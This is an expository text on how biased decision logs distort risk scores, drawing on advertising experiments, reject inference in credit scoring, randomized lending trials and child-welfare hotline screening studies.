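Researchers can measure the bias directly if they have an experiment. They find the true effect by comparing the randomized groups, then discard the control group and check whether the remaining data give the same answer. In *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018) did this with 15 advertising experiments on Facebook, each with between 2 million and 150 million users (Gordon and Zettelmeyer, 2016). Log-based methods often failed to match the experimental results.

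*Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) repeated the exercise with 663 experiments, which had a median of 7.3 million users. Facebook had randomly split each campaign's audience into a test group, who could see the advertisement, and a control group, who could not. In the test group, 77% of users saw it. The researchers ignored the control group and compared test-group users who had seen the advertisement with those who had not, adjusting for more than 5,000 features.

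One method matched people with similar propensities, and the other was double machine learning, which is doubly robust. The table gives the median "lift", the percentage by which an advertisement raised the number of people who took a given action.

| Action | Experiment | Matching | Double machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing a page | 29% | 173% | 83% |
| Adding an item to a cart | 18% | 176% | 58% |
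| Buying | 5% | 64% | 24% |

With double machine learning, the median gap between a campaign's estimate and its experimental result was 115 percentage points for page views, 103 for carts and 57 for purchases. In the version published in 2023, the gaps are 115, 107 and 62 points. About three-quarters of the estimates differed from the experimental result by more than chance would explain. Adjusting for the features was still better than not adjusting in about four out of five comparisons.

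Gordon and colleagues attribute the errors in their estimates more to the data than to the models. Facebook uses an auction to choose who sees an advertisement. The auction relies on constantly changing information about each user and each competing bid, which Facebook does not normally keep. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Tunuguntla, who built his own bidding system, kept the details of each bid and recovered the experimental effect accurately. Their own estimates also improved when more of the test group had not seen the advertisement, because this left more people for comparison.

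Researchers found this in job training before they found it in advertising. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde compared the result of a job-training experiment with estimates that used comparison groups from separate surveys. Many of those estimates did not match the experimental result.

### How much of this applies to risk scores?

The errors for advertising look enormous partly because the effects are so small. A risk score needs the level of Y⁰, and the same mistake is smaller on that scale. Suppose 124 people who saw an advertisement bought the product. A true lift of 5% means that about 118 of them would have bought it anyway, while an estimated lift of 24% implies that only 100 would have. The estimate of Y⁰ is then about 15% too low. The same calculation gives about 25% for carts and 29% for page views. (These figures treat the medians as if they came from a single campaign, so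 they are only a rough guide.)

The direction of the error carries over from advertising to medicine. Facebook shows advertisements to people who are already likely to buy, much as hospital staff treat patients who are already likely to fall ill. The people left alone therefore have a lower Y⁰ than the treated people they resemble in the recorded data, so the log underestimates what would have happened without action. This makes advertisements look more effective than they are, but it makes medical treatment look less effective, because treatment is meant to lower the risk.

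The size of the error in the Facebook studies does not carry over to other settings, because it depends on how decisions are made. If a lender's software refuses loans by a rule that uses only recorded features, there may be no unrecorded reasons, though the lender will lack outcomes for the kinds of people it always refuses. A nurse who sees that a patient looks grey may be responding to something that none of 5,000 recorded features would capture. The Facebook studies do show that a huge log, thousands of features and a flexible model are not enough to make an estimate trustworthy.

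### Adding a small randomized sample

A small experiment can reveal the bias in a large log. Suppose the organisation leaves 100 randomly chosen type B cases untreated and 50 of them end badly. The gap between this 50% and the log's 35% is a little over twice its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance. A sample of 25 would be too small to distinguish bias from chance.

Simply adding the new cases to the log would waste them. With the original log, the combined rate would be 85 out of 200, or 42.5%. With a log a hundred times as large, it would be 35.1%, and the experiment would have almost no effect on it.

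A better method uses each source for the cases it can speak to. Staff first write down what they would do in each case, and the organisation then leaves alone a random 100 of the type B cases they would have acted on. About 54 of these end badly. The log already gives the untreated risk for the 20% of cases that staff leave alone, so the estimate for type B is

0.20 × 35% + 0.80 × 54% = 50%

with a standard error of about 4 points. This does not require any assumption about hidden reasons. It does mean withholding action from people whom staff had just judged to need it, which would be indefensible for a child in danger. As D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, observes, high stakes make careful evaluation essential and also make it harder. A lender that grants loans to a random sample of applicants, as the lender Monedo did, mainly risks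 money.

The log is more useful when there are many kinds of case. If type B has ten subtypes, a random sample of 100 contains about ten of each, and the standard error for a single subtype is about 16 points. A large log can estimate the differences between subtypes much more precisely, so the sample is needed only to estimate one correction for all of them, here about 15 points with a standard error of about 5. This works only if hidden reasons bias every subtype by about the same amount. Letting the correction vary by subtype relaxes that assumption but requires a larger sample.

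Gordon and colleagues suggest that a platform run experiments on some advertising campaigns, learn how the true effect relates to an easily collected measure, such as purchases that follow a click, and use that relationship to predict the effects of other campaigns. A health service could similarly run experiments in a few hospitals and use the results to correct estimates from the rest, provided that doctors' unrecorded reasons for their decisions were much the same everywhere.

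If staff treat fewer patients when they have no score, even a holdout that withholds only the score can narrow the range for untreated risk, because it works like assignment to a more lenient worker.

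## What have lenders learned about applicants they would have refused?

In 2012 the American online lender LendingClub made 53,367 loans whose outcomes are now known, and 8,644 of them ended in default. It rejected 337,277 applications that year, according to *Hidden Tails* (2026), and nobody knows how many of those applicants would have repaid. Lenders could train a scorecard, a model that scores applicants for risk, on only about one in seven of these applications, all of which had passed an earlier screening. They will then train the next scorecard on the applicants this one approves.

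The records of the two groups also differ. For a loan that LendingClub made, its credit department may have reduced the recorded amount, whereas for a refused application the recorded amount is what the applicant asked for.

### Guessing the missing repayments

Reject inference assigns likely repayment outcomes to refused applicants so that a new scorecard can learn from them too. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Katsas et al., 2019) describes several methods. The crudest labels every refused applicant as bad. This assumes that the old scorecard never refused anyone who would have repaid, so the new one learns to repeat its mistakes.

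Another method trains a model on accepted borrowers and uses it to label the refused applicants, for example as bad if their predicted risk is above a cut-off. A variant called parceling labels a random share of the refused applicants in each score band as bad. If 20% of accepted borrowers in a band defaulted, and the lender guesses that refused applicants in that band are one and a half times as risky, it labels 30% of them bad. The accuracy of this method depends on the lender's guess.

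Reweighting, also called augmentation, applies inverse-propensity weighting to the accepted loans, without making up labels for refused applicants. Because it relies on this weighting, it works only if there is no unmeasured confounding.

Heckman models, named after the economist James Heckman, drop that assumption. They use one equation for approval and another for default, and estimate whether the unexplained parts of the two are correlated. If people approved despite a weak application repay more often than their features suggest, the estimates imply that loan officers saw something good in them and that refused applicants are worse than theirs suggest. The method assumes that the unexplained parts follow a joint normal distribution, the two-variable version of the bell curve.

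In self-learning, a model trained on accepted borrowers labels the refused applicants it is most confident about. The lender adds them to the training data, refits the model, and repeats the process. This works only if the model is usually right when it is confident, which is doubtful for applicants unlike any it was trained on.

Which method could work depends on how the lender made its past decisions. Banasik and Crook (2007) point out in *Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection* that reweighting is impossible if a lender followed a fixed rule exactly, because everyone it accepted had a 100% chance of acceptance and so gets a weight of 1. A Heckman model does not help either, since the approval equation leaves nothing unexplained. If the rule excluded all unemployed applicants, the records contain no information on how unemployment affects repayment.

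*AI-BAAM* (2025) used a scorecard trained on approved Malaysian businesses to rescore 264 that had been turned down. The scorecard rated 256 as high risk, 8 as medium and none as low, which the paper presents as a sign that the refusals reflected genuine risk. But the training data included no repayment outcomes for refused businesses, so the ratings cannot show whether those businesses would have repaid.

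*The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines 9,780 applications to a German bank, which accepted 4,000 of them and recorded 169 defaults. Its author co-published a reject-inference analysis of the same applications in 2013, and now concludes that the data do not identify what the method was supposed to correct. The paper also cites a 2026 study by Scarone and Baeza-Yates, which found that repeated retraining with reject inference can raise accuracy while recall, the share of bad cases the model catches, collapses. This can happen because defaults are often rare. If 4% of borrowers default, a model that labels everyone safe is 96% accurate but catches no defaults.

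### A lender that accepted almost everyone

A British lender occasionally accepted nearly all applicants, including very poor risks, to collect data that needed no reject inference. One such sample, from 1997, covers 12,208 people and records which of them the lender would normally have refused. Its usual rule would have accepted two-thirds of them, and nearly 30% of those turned out bad, with their accounts going to debt recovery within a year. The rate for the whole sample was 35%, which implies that roughly 45% of the people it would have refused were bad and more than half were good customers.

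*Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?* (Crook and Banasik, 2002) used this sample to compare scorecards by AUC, the probability that a scorecard gives a randomly chosen bad borrower a higher risk than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. On a test sample of all applicants, a scorecard trained only on people the lender would have accepted had an AUC of .7818, and one trained on everybody had .7837, so reject inference could improve the AUC by almost nothing. Reweighting lowered the first scorecard's AUC to .7765.

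Testing only on accepted applicants was a bigger problem than training only on them. With cut-offs set on the training data, the accepted-only scorecard classified 76.2% of accepted applicants correctly but only 70.8% of all applicants, so a lender that tested it in the usual way, on accepted applicants, would have overestimated its accuracy.

The lender had been lenient, so its ordinary records contained many bad loans. To simulate a stricter lender, Banasik and Crook built an approval score from the Scottish applicants and used it to rank the 9,668 from England and Wales. A scorecard trained on only the top fifth had an AUC of .7821, compared with .8049 for one trained on everyone. The Heckman-type correction made almost no difference (.7844 with it, .7842 without), and reweighting did much worse, at .7362.

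This happened because the weights made 167 accepted applicants in the training data, whom the approval model had expected to be refused, represent about 5,000 applicants who really were refused. About 90% of those 167 repaid, compared with only 61% of the refused applicants.

A stricter lender's scorecard would also have classified 70.2% of all applicants correctly, compared with 73.7% for one trained on everyone. Setting the same scorecard's cut-off to match the true proportion of bad applicants would have raised its accuracy to 72.6%, so about two-thirds of the loss came from not knowing how risky applicants were overall. Barakova, Glennon and Palvia, in *Sample selection bias in acquisition credit scoring models*, found something similar in American credit-bureau records, where ignoring refused applicants made forecasts less accurate but hardly changed how they ranked applicants.

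### Monedo's random approvals

The most detailed recent evidence comes from Monedo, an online lender that made small loans in Spain. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) analysed 59,593 applications to Monedo from 2013 to 2019. The lender had scored most of them, accepting 39,579 and refusing 18,047. It approved another 1,967 at random, without scoring them, to get a sample of everyone who applies. Borrowers fell behind for at least three months in a row on 39% of the loans accepted after scoring and 66% of the loans in the random sample.

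These counts cannot reflect Monedo's real approval rate. If it had accepted 69% of applicants, as the counts imply, the bad rate for all applicants could not exceed 58% even if every refused applicant had defaulted, yet the overall bad rate was 66%. Kozodoi and colleagues give Monedo's historical approval rate as 20% to 40%. At 30%, the overall bad rate implies that about 78% of refused applicants would have defaulted and 22% would have repaid.

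The researchers trained scorecards on the accepted loans, with or without reject inference, and tested them on the random sample. The last column gives the share of accepted loans that would be bad if the lender accepted the applicants each scorecard rated safest, averaged over acceptance rates from 20% to 40%.

| Training method | AUC | Bad rate among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Label all refused applicants bad | .6676 | 31.4% |
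| Heckman-type model (bivariate probit) | .7444 | 30.2% |
| Ignore refused applicants | .7984 | 23.9% |
| Two-step Heckman model | .8034 | 23.8% |
| Parceling | .8038 | 24.0% |
| Reweighting | .8040 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | .8166 | 22.1% |

The researchers' own method did best, and would have avoided just under two bad loans in every hundred. The next three methods differed so little from ignoring refused applicants that, in a test on 1,967 loans, the differences could be due to chance.

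Bias-aware self-learning first discards the refused applicants least like the accepted ones, whose labels would be unreliable, and those most like them, who add little. A simple model then labels the clearest remaining cases, marking more as bad than good, and a more powerful model learns from the enlarged data. In simulations, the best scorecards used labels for only about 3% to 9% of refused applicants. Labelling all of them made the training data resemble the full population but introduced many errors.

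*Combating Sampling Bias* reports that a similar method, used in a deployed scorecard, raised approvals by up to 8.8% at about the same default rate. Live use is a fairer test than rescoring old refusals because the lender can see whether the newly approved borrowers repay, though it still leaves out everyone the new scorecard refuses.

### Predicting how well a scorecard will do

A lender choosing between scorecards needs to know how each would perform on everyone who applies. Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues trained many versions of a scorecard and ranked them by AUC, first on accepted borrowers and then on an unbiased sample. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.01, so the usual test on accepted borrowers was practically no help in picking the best version.

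The 2024 study proposes a remedy called Bayesian evaluation, which adds refused applicants to the test data and draws their outcomes at random, using their old scores as probabilities. An applicant whose old score was 70% is labeled bad in about 70% of the draws. The lender calculates the scorecard's performance for each draw and averages the results.

The researchers compared each method's estimate of a scorecard's performance with the scorecard's actual performance on the random sample. The table gives each method's typical error (root mean squared error).

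| Evaluation method | Error in AUC | Error in bad rate |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted loans only | .1234 | .0356 |
| Reweighting | .1277 | .0315 |
| Doubly robust | | .1167 |
| Bayesian evaluation | .0111 | .0130 |

Bayesian evaluation estimated AUC about eleven times as accurately as testing on accepted loans did. But it relies on the old scores being roughly right for refused applicants. Simulations suggest that using even poor scores is better than leaving those applicants out, although the errors that remained were much larger. Monedo could confirm that its old scores were good enough only because it had a random sample.

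Doubly robust evaluation did badly for several reasons. It requires a model of the scorecard's errors, which could be trained only on accepted loans, with thousands of features. That model then had to extrapolate to kinds of applicants Monedo had rarely or never accepted. The method also adds up errors loan by loan, so it cannot estimate AUC, which compares pairs of borrowers. Kozodoi and colleagues also changed the formula to multiply both the scorecard's known errors on accepted loans and its predicted errors on refused ones by the weights, so the usual guarantee does not apply. Their result is evidence against this adaptation and weaker evidence against the standard method, though that would also be unreliable for kinds of applicants Monedo had never accepted.

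These comparisons used Monedo's random sample only to test the scorecards. An appendix illustrates the bias with a model that was trained on the random sample. It did better on all four measures than a model trained on accepted loans, which suggests that even a small random sample can be useful for training. The researchers did not compare it with reject inference or try training on the random sample and accepted loans together.

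### What a random sample costs

About 1,298 of the 1,967 random loans (66%) went bad. The same number of ordinary loans would have included about 767 bad ones (39%), so the random sample produced roughly 531 more bad loans.

To estimate losses in dollars, Kozodoi and colleagues use American figures for small loans, with an average of $375 lent at 17.33% interest, and assume that the lender recovers half of what a defaulter owes. On those assumptions, a good loan earns $65 and a bad one loses $155, so the lender is $220 worse off when a loan is bad instead of good. The 531 extra bad loans would therefore cost about $117,000, or $59 for each loan in the sample. If Monedo would otherwise have refused 70% of these people and lent the money to nobody else, the loss would be nearer $145,000.

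Kozodoi and colleagues report that a lender would gain $29.27 on a $375 loan by using Bayesian evaluation to choose its acceptance rate. They call this a profit increase of about 8%, but the 8% is a share of the amount lent, or about eight cents per dollar. The largest gain they report elsewhere in the paper is lower, at 5.67 cents per dollar. The abstract of the published version, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2025), omits the 8% and gives a gain of up to 5.76 cents.

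If a lender used a random sample to choose its acceptance rate and gained as much, it would recover the $117,000 after about 4,000 loans at a gain of $29.27 each, or 5,400 loans at 5.76 cents per dollar. If the sample only improved the scorecard as much as self-learning did, a gain of $2.97 a loan, recovery would take about 39,000 loans, nearly as many as Monedo accepted in the whole dataset. The larger gain cannot be counted as a return on the sample, because it came from a method that does not need random approvals. These estimates also use assumed prices, not Monedo's. At those prices, a lender loses money once about 30% of its loans go bad, and Monedo's ordinary bad rate was 39%.

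A smaller sample might be enough to set a cut-off. With 200 random loans, a lender could estimate the overall bad rate to within about 7 percentage points, which would cost about $12,000 on the same assumptions. In the British data, knowing the overall bad rate restored most of the accuracy a strict lender had lost. But 200 loans are far too few to train a scorecard with thousands of features.

### Randomizing near the cut-off

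A lender can avoid the worst losses by randomizing only borderline applicants. Karlan and Zinman (2007), in *Expanding Credit Access*, did this with a South African lender whose managers suspected that branch staff were too strict. Loan officers sorted refused applicants into hopeless and marginal cases, and a computer randomly selected which marginal applicants they should approve. The sample size was 787, according to Innovations for Poverty Action. A typical loan was $127 over four months, at an annual rate of 200%.

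These loans appear to have been profitable, though much less so than the lender's usual ones. This supports the managers' suspicion, but the data would make a poor training set for a scorecard. Officers followed the instruction to approve in only 53% of cases, since their pay gave them reason to avoid risk. Their unrecorded reasons therefore still influenced which of the selected applicants got loans, which the lottery was meant to prevent.

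Karlan and Zinman (2011), in *Microcredit in Theory and Practice*, describe a later experiment with First Macro Bank near Manila, in which software made the initial decision using a credit score from 0 to 100. The software refused applicants who scored below 31 and approved those who scored above 59. It randomly approved 60% of those who scored from 31 to 45 and 85% of those who scored from 46 to 59. One stated purpose was to supply data for revising the scorecard.

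Of 2,158 applicants, 1,601 fell in the two bands where approval was randomized, and the software assigned 1,272 of them to get a loan. The bank wrote off 7.4% of the loans it made in the sample. Because the bank knew the odds of approval, it could weight an approved applicant in the lower band by 1/0.6, or about 1.7, and one in the upper band by about 1.2. In the British reweighting, by contrast, 37 accepted applicants at the bottom of the range represented 4,641 applicants, an average weight of 125.

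The bank's data were incomplete, because 351 of the 1,272 never received a loan. Some had withdrawn, and others had failed later checks. The experiment also provided no information about the 166 applicants who scored below 31.

### Smaller loans and changing odds

Smaller loans also reduce the cost of learning. If Monedo had lent its random applicants half as much, each default would have cost half as much on the same assumptions. But someone who repays $190 might not have managed $375, and the lender wants to predict repayment of the larger loan. *Optimal Information Acquisition Strategies* (2024) analyses lenders that learn about borrowers by varying both the amount and the interest rate. Under some patterns of demand, the best plan in its model is a single "grand experiment", after which the lender keeps offering the same terms.

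Bandit methods, which adjust the odds of each option as results come in, could extend random approval below the cut-off while giving better odds to applicants with smaller expected losses. A lender could use the rule that Adyen tested on payments, with two options (lend or refuse), γ set to 100, and the gap measured as expected loss per dollar lent. An applicant with an expected loss of 1 cent per dollar would then have a one in three chance of a loan. The chance would be one in thirty for an applicant with an expected loss of 28 cents, which is about the average for Monedo's refused applicants on the assumptions above.

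Every kind of applicant then has some chance of a loan, which satisfies positivity, although the riskiest would carry a weight of 30. Lenders also wait longer for outcomes than payment companies do. Adyen learns at once whether a transaction succeeded, but Monedo had to wait at least three months to see a borrower default, and a mortgage lender might wait years.

### Harm to borrowers and limits in law

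Unlike a medical holdout, which withholds something useful, a lender's random sample gives applicants the loans they asked for. But the loans turned out badly for the two-thirds of Monedo's sample who fell at least three months behind on payments. A default can damage someone's credit record, bring debt collectors and make it harder to pay other debts.

In South Africa, six to twelve months later, applicants selected for approval were more likely to have kept their jobs, had higher incomes and were less likely to have gone hungry, though they reported more stress. Their credit scores were no worse after one to two years. In Manila, selected applicants ended up with fewer businesses and employees and slightly lower well-being, but were better able to cope with risks. Both experiments left out the least creditworthy applicants, so neither shows what happens to people far below a cut-off. Average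 results can also look good even when the minority who default are seriously harmed.

Neither lender told applicants that chance had played a part. A lender could reduce the harm by promising to forgive defaults in the random sample, but borrowers who knew this would have less reason to repay, so their outcomes would no longer show what happens with an ordinary loan. Forgiving the debts afterwards avoids this problem as long as later applicants do not hear of it.

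The law may rule out some designs. The European Union's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive lets lenders grant credit only if their assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay as agreed. Deliberately approving people with a predicted default risk of 78% is hard to justify under that rule, but approving applicants just below a cautious cut-off may be allowed. American mortgage lenders must also make a reasonable, good-faith judgement that a borrower can repay.

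The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination by race, sex and other protected characteristics, and entitles refused applicants to specific reasons. A lottery with the same odds for everyone in a score band does not itself favour any group, but officers who override it might. Giving reasons is easier when the lottery only adds approvals, because everyone still refused has failed the ordinary test. If the lottery also refuses people who would normally pass, as Manila's may have done, the true reason for some refusals is chance.

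## What has child welfare screening shown?

A child protection agency can't leave high-risk cases uninvestigated to see what happens, the way a lender can approve risky loans, so researchers have had to use logs to estimate what the risk would be without an investigation. The main example is Coston and colleagues' study of the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

### The screening decision

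When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect, a hotline worker considers the allegation and the family's history, then either screens the call in, which opens an investigation, or screens it out. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes what happens in Allegheny after a call is screened in. An investigator visits the home, talks to people such as teachers and relatives, and must finish within 60 days. The agency may then offer services, and in severe cases a court orders the child's removal.

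Pennsylvania requires an investigation whenever a report alleges abuse as state law defines it, so the county's records cannot show what happens to those families without one. Workers decide whether to investigate the other reports, which mostly allege neglect. These made up 85% of the referrals from 2010 to 2019 that Rittenhouse and colleagues studied, and staff investigated 44% of these discretionary reports.

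A model trained on observed outcomes underrates the families whom past investigations helped. Suppose a hotline hears about 100 families with a long record of reports and 100 without one. Of the families with a record, 40% would be reported again within six months if nobody investigated and 15% if someone did, and workers investigate 80% of them. Of the others, 25% would be reported again if left alone and 15% if investigated, and workers investigate 20%. The observed rates are

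0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 15% = 20% for families with a long record

0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 15% = 23% for the others

The ordinary model ranks the two groups in the wrong order. A hotline that followed it would stop investigating the families who benefit most.

### The Allegheny study

Coston and colleagues had data on more than 30,000 calls, with over 1,000 features for each. The features included the type of allegation and the worker's ratings of risk and danger. They also covered the age, race and gender of everyone involved and their history with the courts, child welfare and mental health services. The researchers trained one model on the observed outcomes of all calls. To estimate the untreated risk, they trained another on screened-out calls alone.

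Coston and colleagues used a new referral within six months as their outcome. Earlier researchers had predicted foster placement, which is closer to serious harm, but the county observes placement only for families it investigates. The log therefore has no information about placement when the county screens a referral out, while a new referral can follow either decision.

Both models were random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Weighting the screened-out calls to resemble all calls did not improve the results.

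### Three tests with conflicting verdicts

The researchers tested both models against the observed outcomes of all calls, then against those of screened-out calls only, and then with a doubly robust method that estimates the untreated outcome for every call. The invented hotline above shows why these tests can give different results. The table gives the average error of a model that predicts the observed rates (20% and 23%) and one that predicts the untreated risks (40% and 25%).

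| Test | Model of observed outcomes | Model of untreated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Observed outcomes, all families | No error | 11 points too high |
| Screened-out families only | 5.6 points too low | No error |
| Doubly robust, all families | 11 points too low | No error |

The first test penalises the untreated-risk model for every family that an investigation helped. The second uses the right kind of outcome, but the ordinary model makes its worst mistakes on families with a long record, and only 20 of the 100 screened-out families have one, so those mistakes barely affect its score. The doubly robust test weights these families by their share of all calls.

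In the real data, the ordinary model looked better when tested on observed outcomes, and the untreated-risk model appeared to overestimate risk. The two models performed about equally well when tested on screened-out calls alone. In the doubly robust test, the untreated-risk model ranked families better and gave more accurate probabilities, while the ordinary model underestimated risk. An agency that relied on either of the simpler tests would have had no reason to replace its ordinary model.

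Nobody knows the true untreated outcomes in Allegheny, but Coston and colleagues knew the true outcomes in the simulation described earlier, and the doubly robust test was the most accurate there too. Adding the past decision as a feature did not correct the ordinary model. But the simulation met all the assumptions by design, so it supports the method without showing that hotline records meet those assumptions.

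### Comparing the scores with later decisions

Coston and colleagues also checked the models against the decisions social workers made after a call came in. If the workers judge risk well, children placed outside the home should have the highest scores, followed by those offered services, those only investigated and those screened out. The untreated-risk model's scores followed this order, but the ordinary model rated more cases as high-risk among the screened-out families than in any other group.

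The researchers then compared the models by supposing that the hotline investigated the half of calls each model rated riskiest, which was about the hotline's usual share. Using the untreated-risk model, the hotline would have caught 73% of the children who were later placed, compared with only about half using the ordinary model, no more than it would catch by choosing calls at random. The gap was even larger for families who accepted services.

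The models' rankings of investigated families showed the same pattern. For predicting placement, the untreated-risk model had an AUC of 0.62 and the ordinary model 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. Even 0.62 is weak. The county's own tool, trained directly on placements, reached about 0.76, though on different data.

### What the records leave out

Both the untreated-risk model and the doubly robust test assume that the records contain what the screeners knew. Coston and colleagues say this assumption cannot be tested but may be reasonable, because the features cover most of the information call workers use.

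In a review of research on its tool, Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) cites interviews and observations by Kawakami and colleagues, who found that screeners build a causal story from the details of an allegation and use it to decide whether to follow the score. A category such as "inadequate physical care" leaves out most of those details. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of discussions in which caseworkers often explained a disagreement with the score by saying that the algorithm lacked context and gave too much weight to the past. People may give such reasons after making up their minds, though, so the transcripts do not prove that context drove the decisions.

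The workers' danger ratings help the Allegheny study here, because they may reflect a caller's tone or a worrying detail that no other feature records. The county's review reports that screeners' decisions matched such ratings more closely than they matched the tool's score. But the ratings run only from 1 to 3, and two calls with the same rating can differ substantially.

During the tool's first year, a technical fault caused the software to display some incorrect scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screeners' decisions agreed more closely with the correct scores than with the displayed ones. The correct scores came from county records, so the screeners were probably getting much of the same information by other means. This is some indirect evidence that the records contain much of what matters, though not that they contain all of it.

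If workers also acted on worries they did not record, the model underestimates untreated risk. The study gives no range for this error, but the later methods for bounding hidden differences could provide one.

### Reports, harm and the judgement of social workers

A new referral shows that someone called the hotline again, whether or not a child was harmed. Parents in a custody dispute may report each other repeatedly, while a child whom no teacher or doctor sees may be harmed without anyone calling. An investigation can also bring a family into contact with more people who are required to report concerns, so re-referrals could rise even if the investigation made the child safer.

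Foster placement is a closer measure of harm, but it reflects the judgement of social workers and courts, so checking whether a predictor agrees with them is circular if their judgement is biased. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite research in Michigan that found that calls about Black children were 55% more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for later maltreatment.

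If Allegheny's workers investigated families in some group and removed their children more readily than the danger justified, a model that gave higher scores to often-investigated families would agree better with placements, even if those families were not at greater risk. This could explain some of the untreated-risk model's advantage. However, placement is partly independent of the screener's opinion, because it follows a home visit by a different worker and requires a court order.

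### Equal error rates and the tutoring example

Coston and colleagues argue that comparing a score's error rates across groups, a common way to judge its fairness, is misleading when some groups have received more help. In their example, a model predicts which pupils will fail an exam. Every pupil who sees a tutor passes, but only boys attend because the sessions clash with girls' sports practice.

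Suppose there are 100 boys and 100 girls, and 40 of each would fail without a tutor. The model flags exactly those 80 pupils. Twenty of the flagged boys get a tutor and pass, but none of the flagged girls get one, so 80 boys and 60 girls pass. The observed false positive rate, the share of passing pupils who had been flagged, is 20 out of 80 for boys (25%) and 0 out of 60 for girls. The model looks biased against boys even though it correctly predicted which pupils would fail without a tutor.

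The same can happen if both sexes have equal access to help. In another version, girls and boys both attend at lunchtime, but the tutor is good at preparing only boys. The flagged boys again pass and count as false alarms, while the flagged girls fail as predicted. If the school stopped flagging those 20 boys to equalise the rates, the boys could lose their tutor and fail.

Coston and colleagues prove that two groups that are equal on observed outcomes are also equal on untreated outcomes only under a strict balance condition. They prove this for the overall rate of bad outcomes, the reliability of the model's predictions, and its error rates. The condition could hold by coincidence, or if treatment were equally effective in both groups and equally common at each level of risk. They think this is unlikely in child welfare, where research suggests that workers investigate some racial groups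 more often at the same level of risk.

Their simulation shows how a correction can backfire. Two groups had the same untreated risk, but staff acted on 71% of cases in one and 40% in the other. The researchers applied a standard method that adjusts scores to equalise errors in observed outcomes. The table shows the average gap between the score and 1 for people with a bad outcome, so a higher number means the model understated their risk more.

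| Outcome used, and when | Group treated more often | Group treated less often |
|---|---|---|
| Observed, before adjustment | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Observed, after adjustment | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Untreated, before adjustment | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Untreated, after adjustment | 0.58 | 0.64 |

The original model predicted need equally accurately for both groups. The adjustment made its predictions less accurate for both, especially for the group already getting less help.

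Coston and colleagues did not apply this adjustment to the Allegheny data, where the rates were already balanced by race, but they did find the same kind of illusion there. Judged by observed outcomes, the untreated-risk model's probabilities seemed less reliable for some racial groups, because Black families were more likely to have received an intervention that lowered their risk. In the doubly robust test, the probabilities were accurate for both Black and white families, though this again depends on the assumption about the records.

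### Withholding a score from hotline workers

An agency could settle some of these doubts by experiment. Randomly withholding investigations would leave some children in danger and, for many reports, would be illegal. Randomly withholding only the score is more plausible, because workers could still read the family's history and investigate whenever they were worried. But that experiment would measure the outcome without the score, not Y⁰.

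*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial of this kind in a large Colorado county. It ran for 17 months from November 2020 and included 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For about half of the households, chosen at random, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child, based on the estimated chance of removal from home within two years. For the rest, the same software showed no score.

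A household kept its assignment if someone reported it again. In another Colorado trial, by Fitzpatrick and colleagues, assignment depended on the team and the day, so a family without a score at its first referral could get one at its next. Keeping the assignment fixed makes the control group's outcomes a better measure of what happens without the score.

The researchers measured harm with statewide hospital records, starting 30 days after the first referral. Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital visits involving an injury (p = 0.068). They also scored 0.05 standard deviations lower on an index combining six kinds of visit (p = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six kinds in advance but not the way of combining them, and a simple count of separate visits gave a weaker result (p = 0.10). The share of children in the worst 1% of the index was 60% lower, but the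 researchers had not planned that comparison in advance. The trial is encouraging evidence that the score helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

Re-referrals fell by about 5%, which could easily be due to chance. Re-referrals from the police fell by 12.5% and those from schools rose by 7.6%, but neither change was statistically significant. Grimon and Mills conclude that the number of re-referrals is a noisy measure of children's welfare. A model trained to predict re-referrals, like Allegheny's, could therefore miss some of the harm that matters most.

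Teams investigated about 30% of referrals whether or not they saw the score, and seeing it did not lead them to investigate high-scoring children more often. Teams that saw the score seem to have chosen better among families with similar scores. When teams saw a score, the children they screened out had less later harm, and investigators found injuries more often among the children they screened in. Notes from the meetings suggest that teams with the score paid more attention to who lived in the household and what had recently changed.

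The Colorado score apparently changed outcomes without changing how often teams investigated families at each score. This finding complicates the simple account of feedback, in which a higher score always leads to more treatment. An analyst who compared investigation rates before and after the score was introduced could wrongly conclude that later outcomes were safe to use for retraining.

The control group could supply only a little training data for a model that predicts what happens when teams don't have the score. About 2% of the children in the trial were removed from home, which implies fewer than 50 removals among some 2,300 control children. The original model was trained on roughly 500,000 records. The trial also provides little evidence about untreated risk, because teams in both groups left about the same share of families alone.

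A second trial had different results. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) randomized access to a score for 4,752 referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors who saw the score made more foster placements and provided more services for the children at highest predicted risk, and later maltreatment referrals fell. If an agency trains a score on placements and the score leads to more placements, retraining without correcting for that effect will make high scores partly self-fulfilling.

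### The tool Allegheny uses

Allegheny introduced its Family Screening Tool in August 2016. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, explain that the first version contained two models. One predicted whether a child would be removed from home within two years. The other predicted whether a child whose referral was screened out would be referred again within two years, which is close to the target Coston and colleagues later chose. Screeners saw the higher of the two scores.

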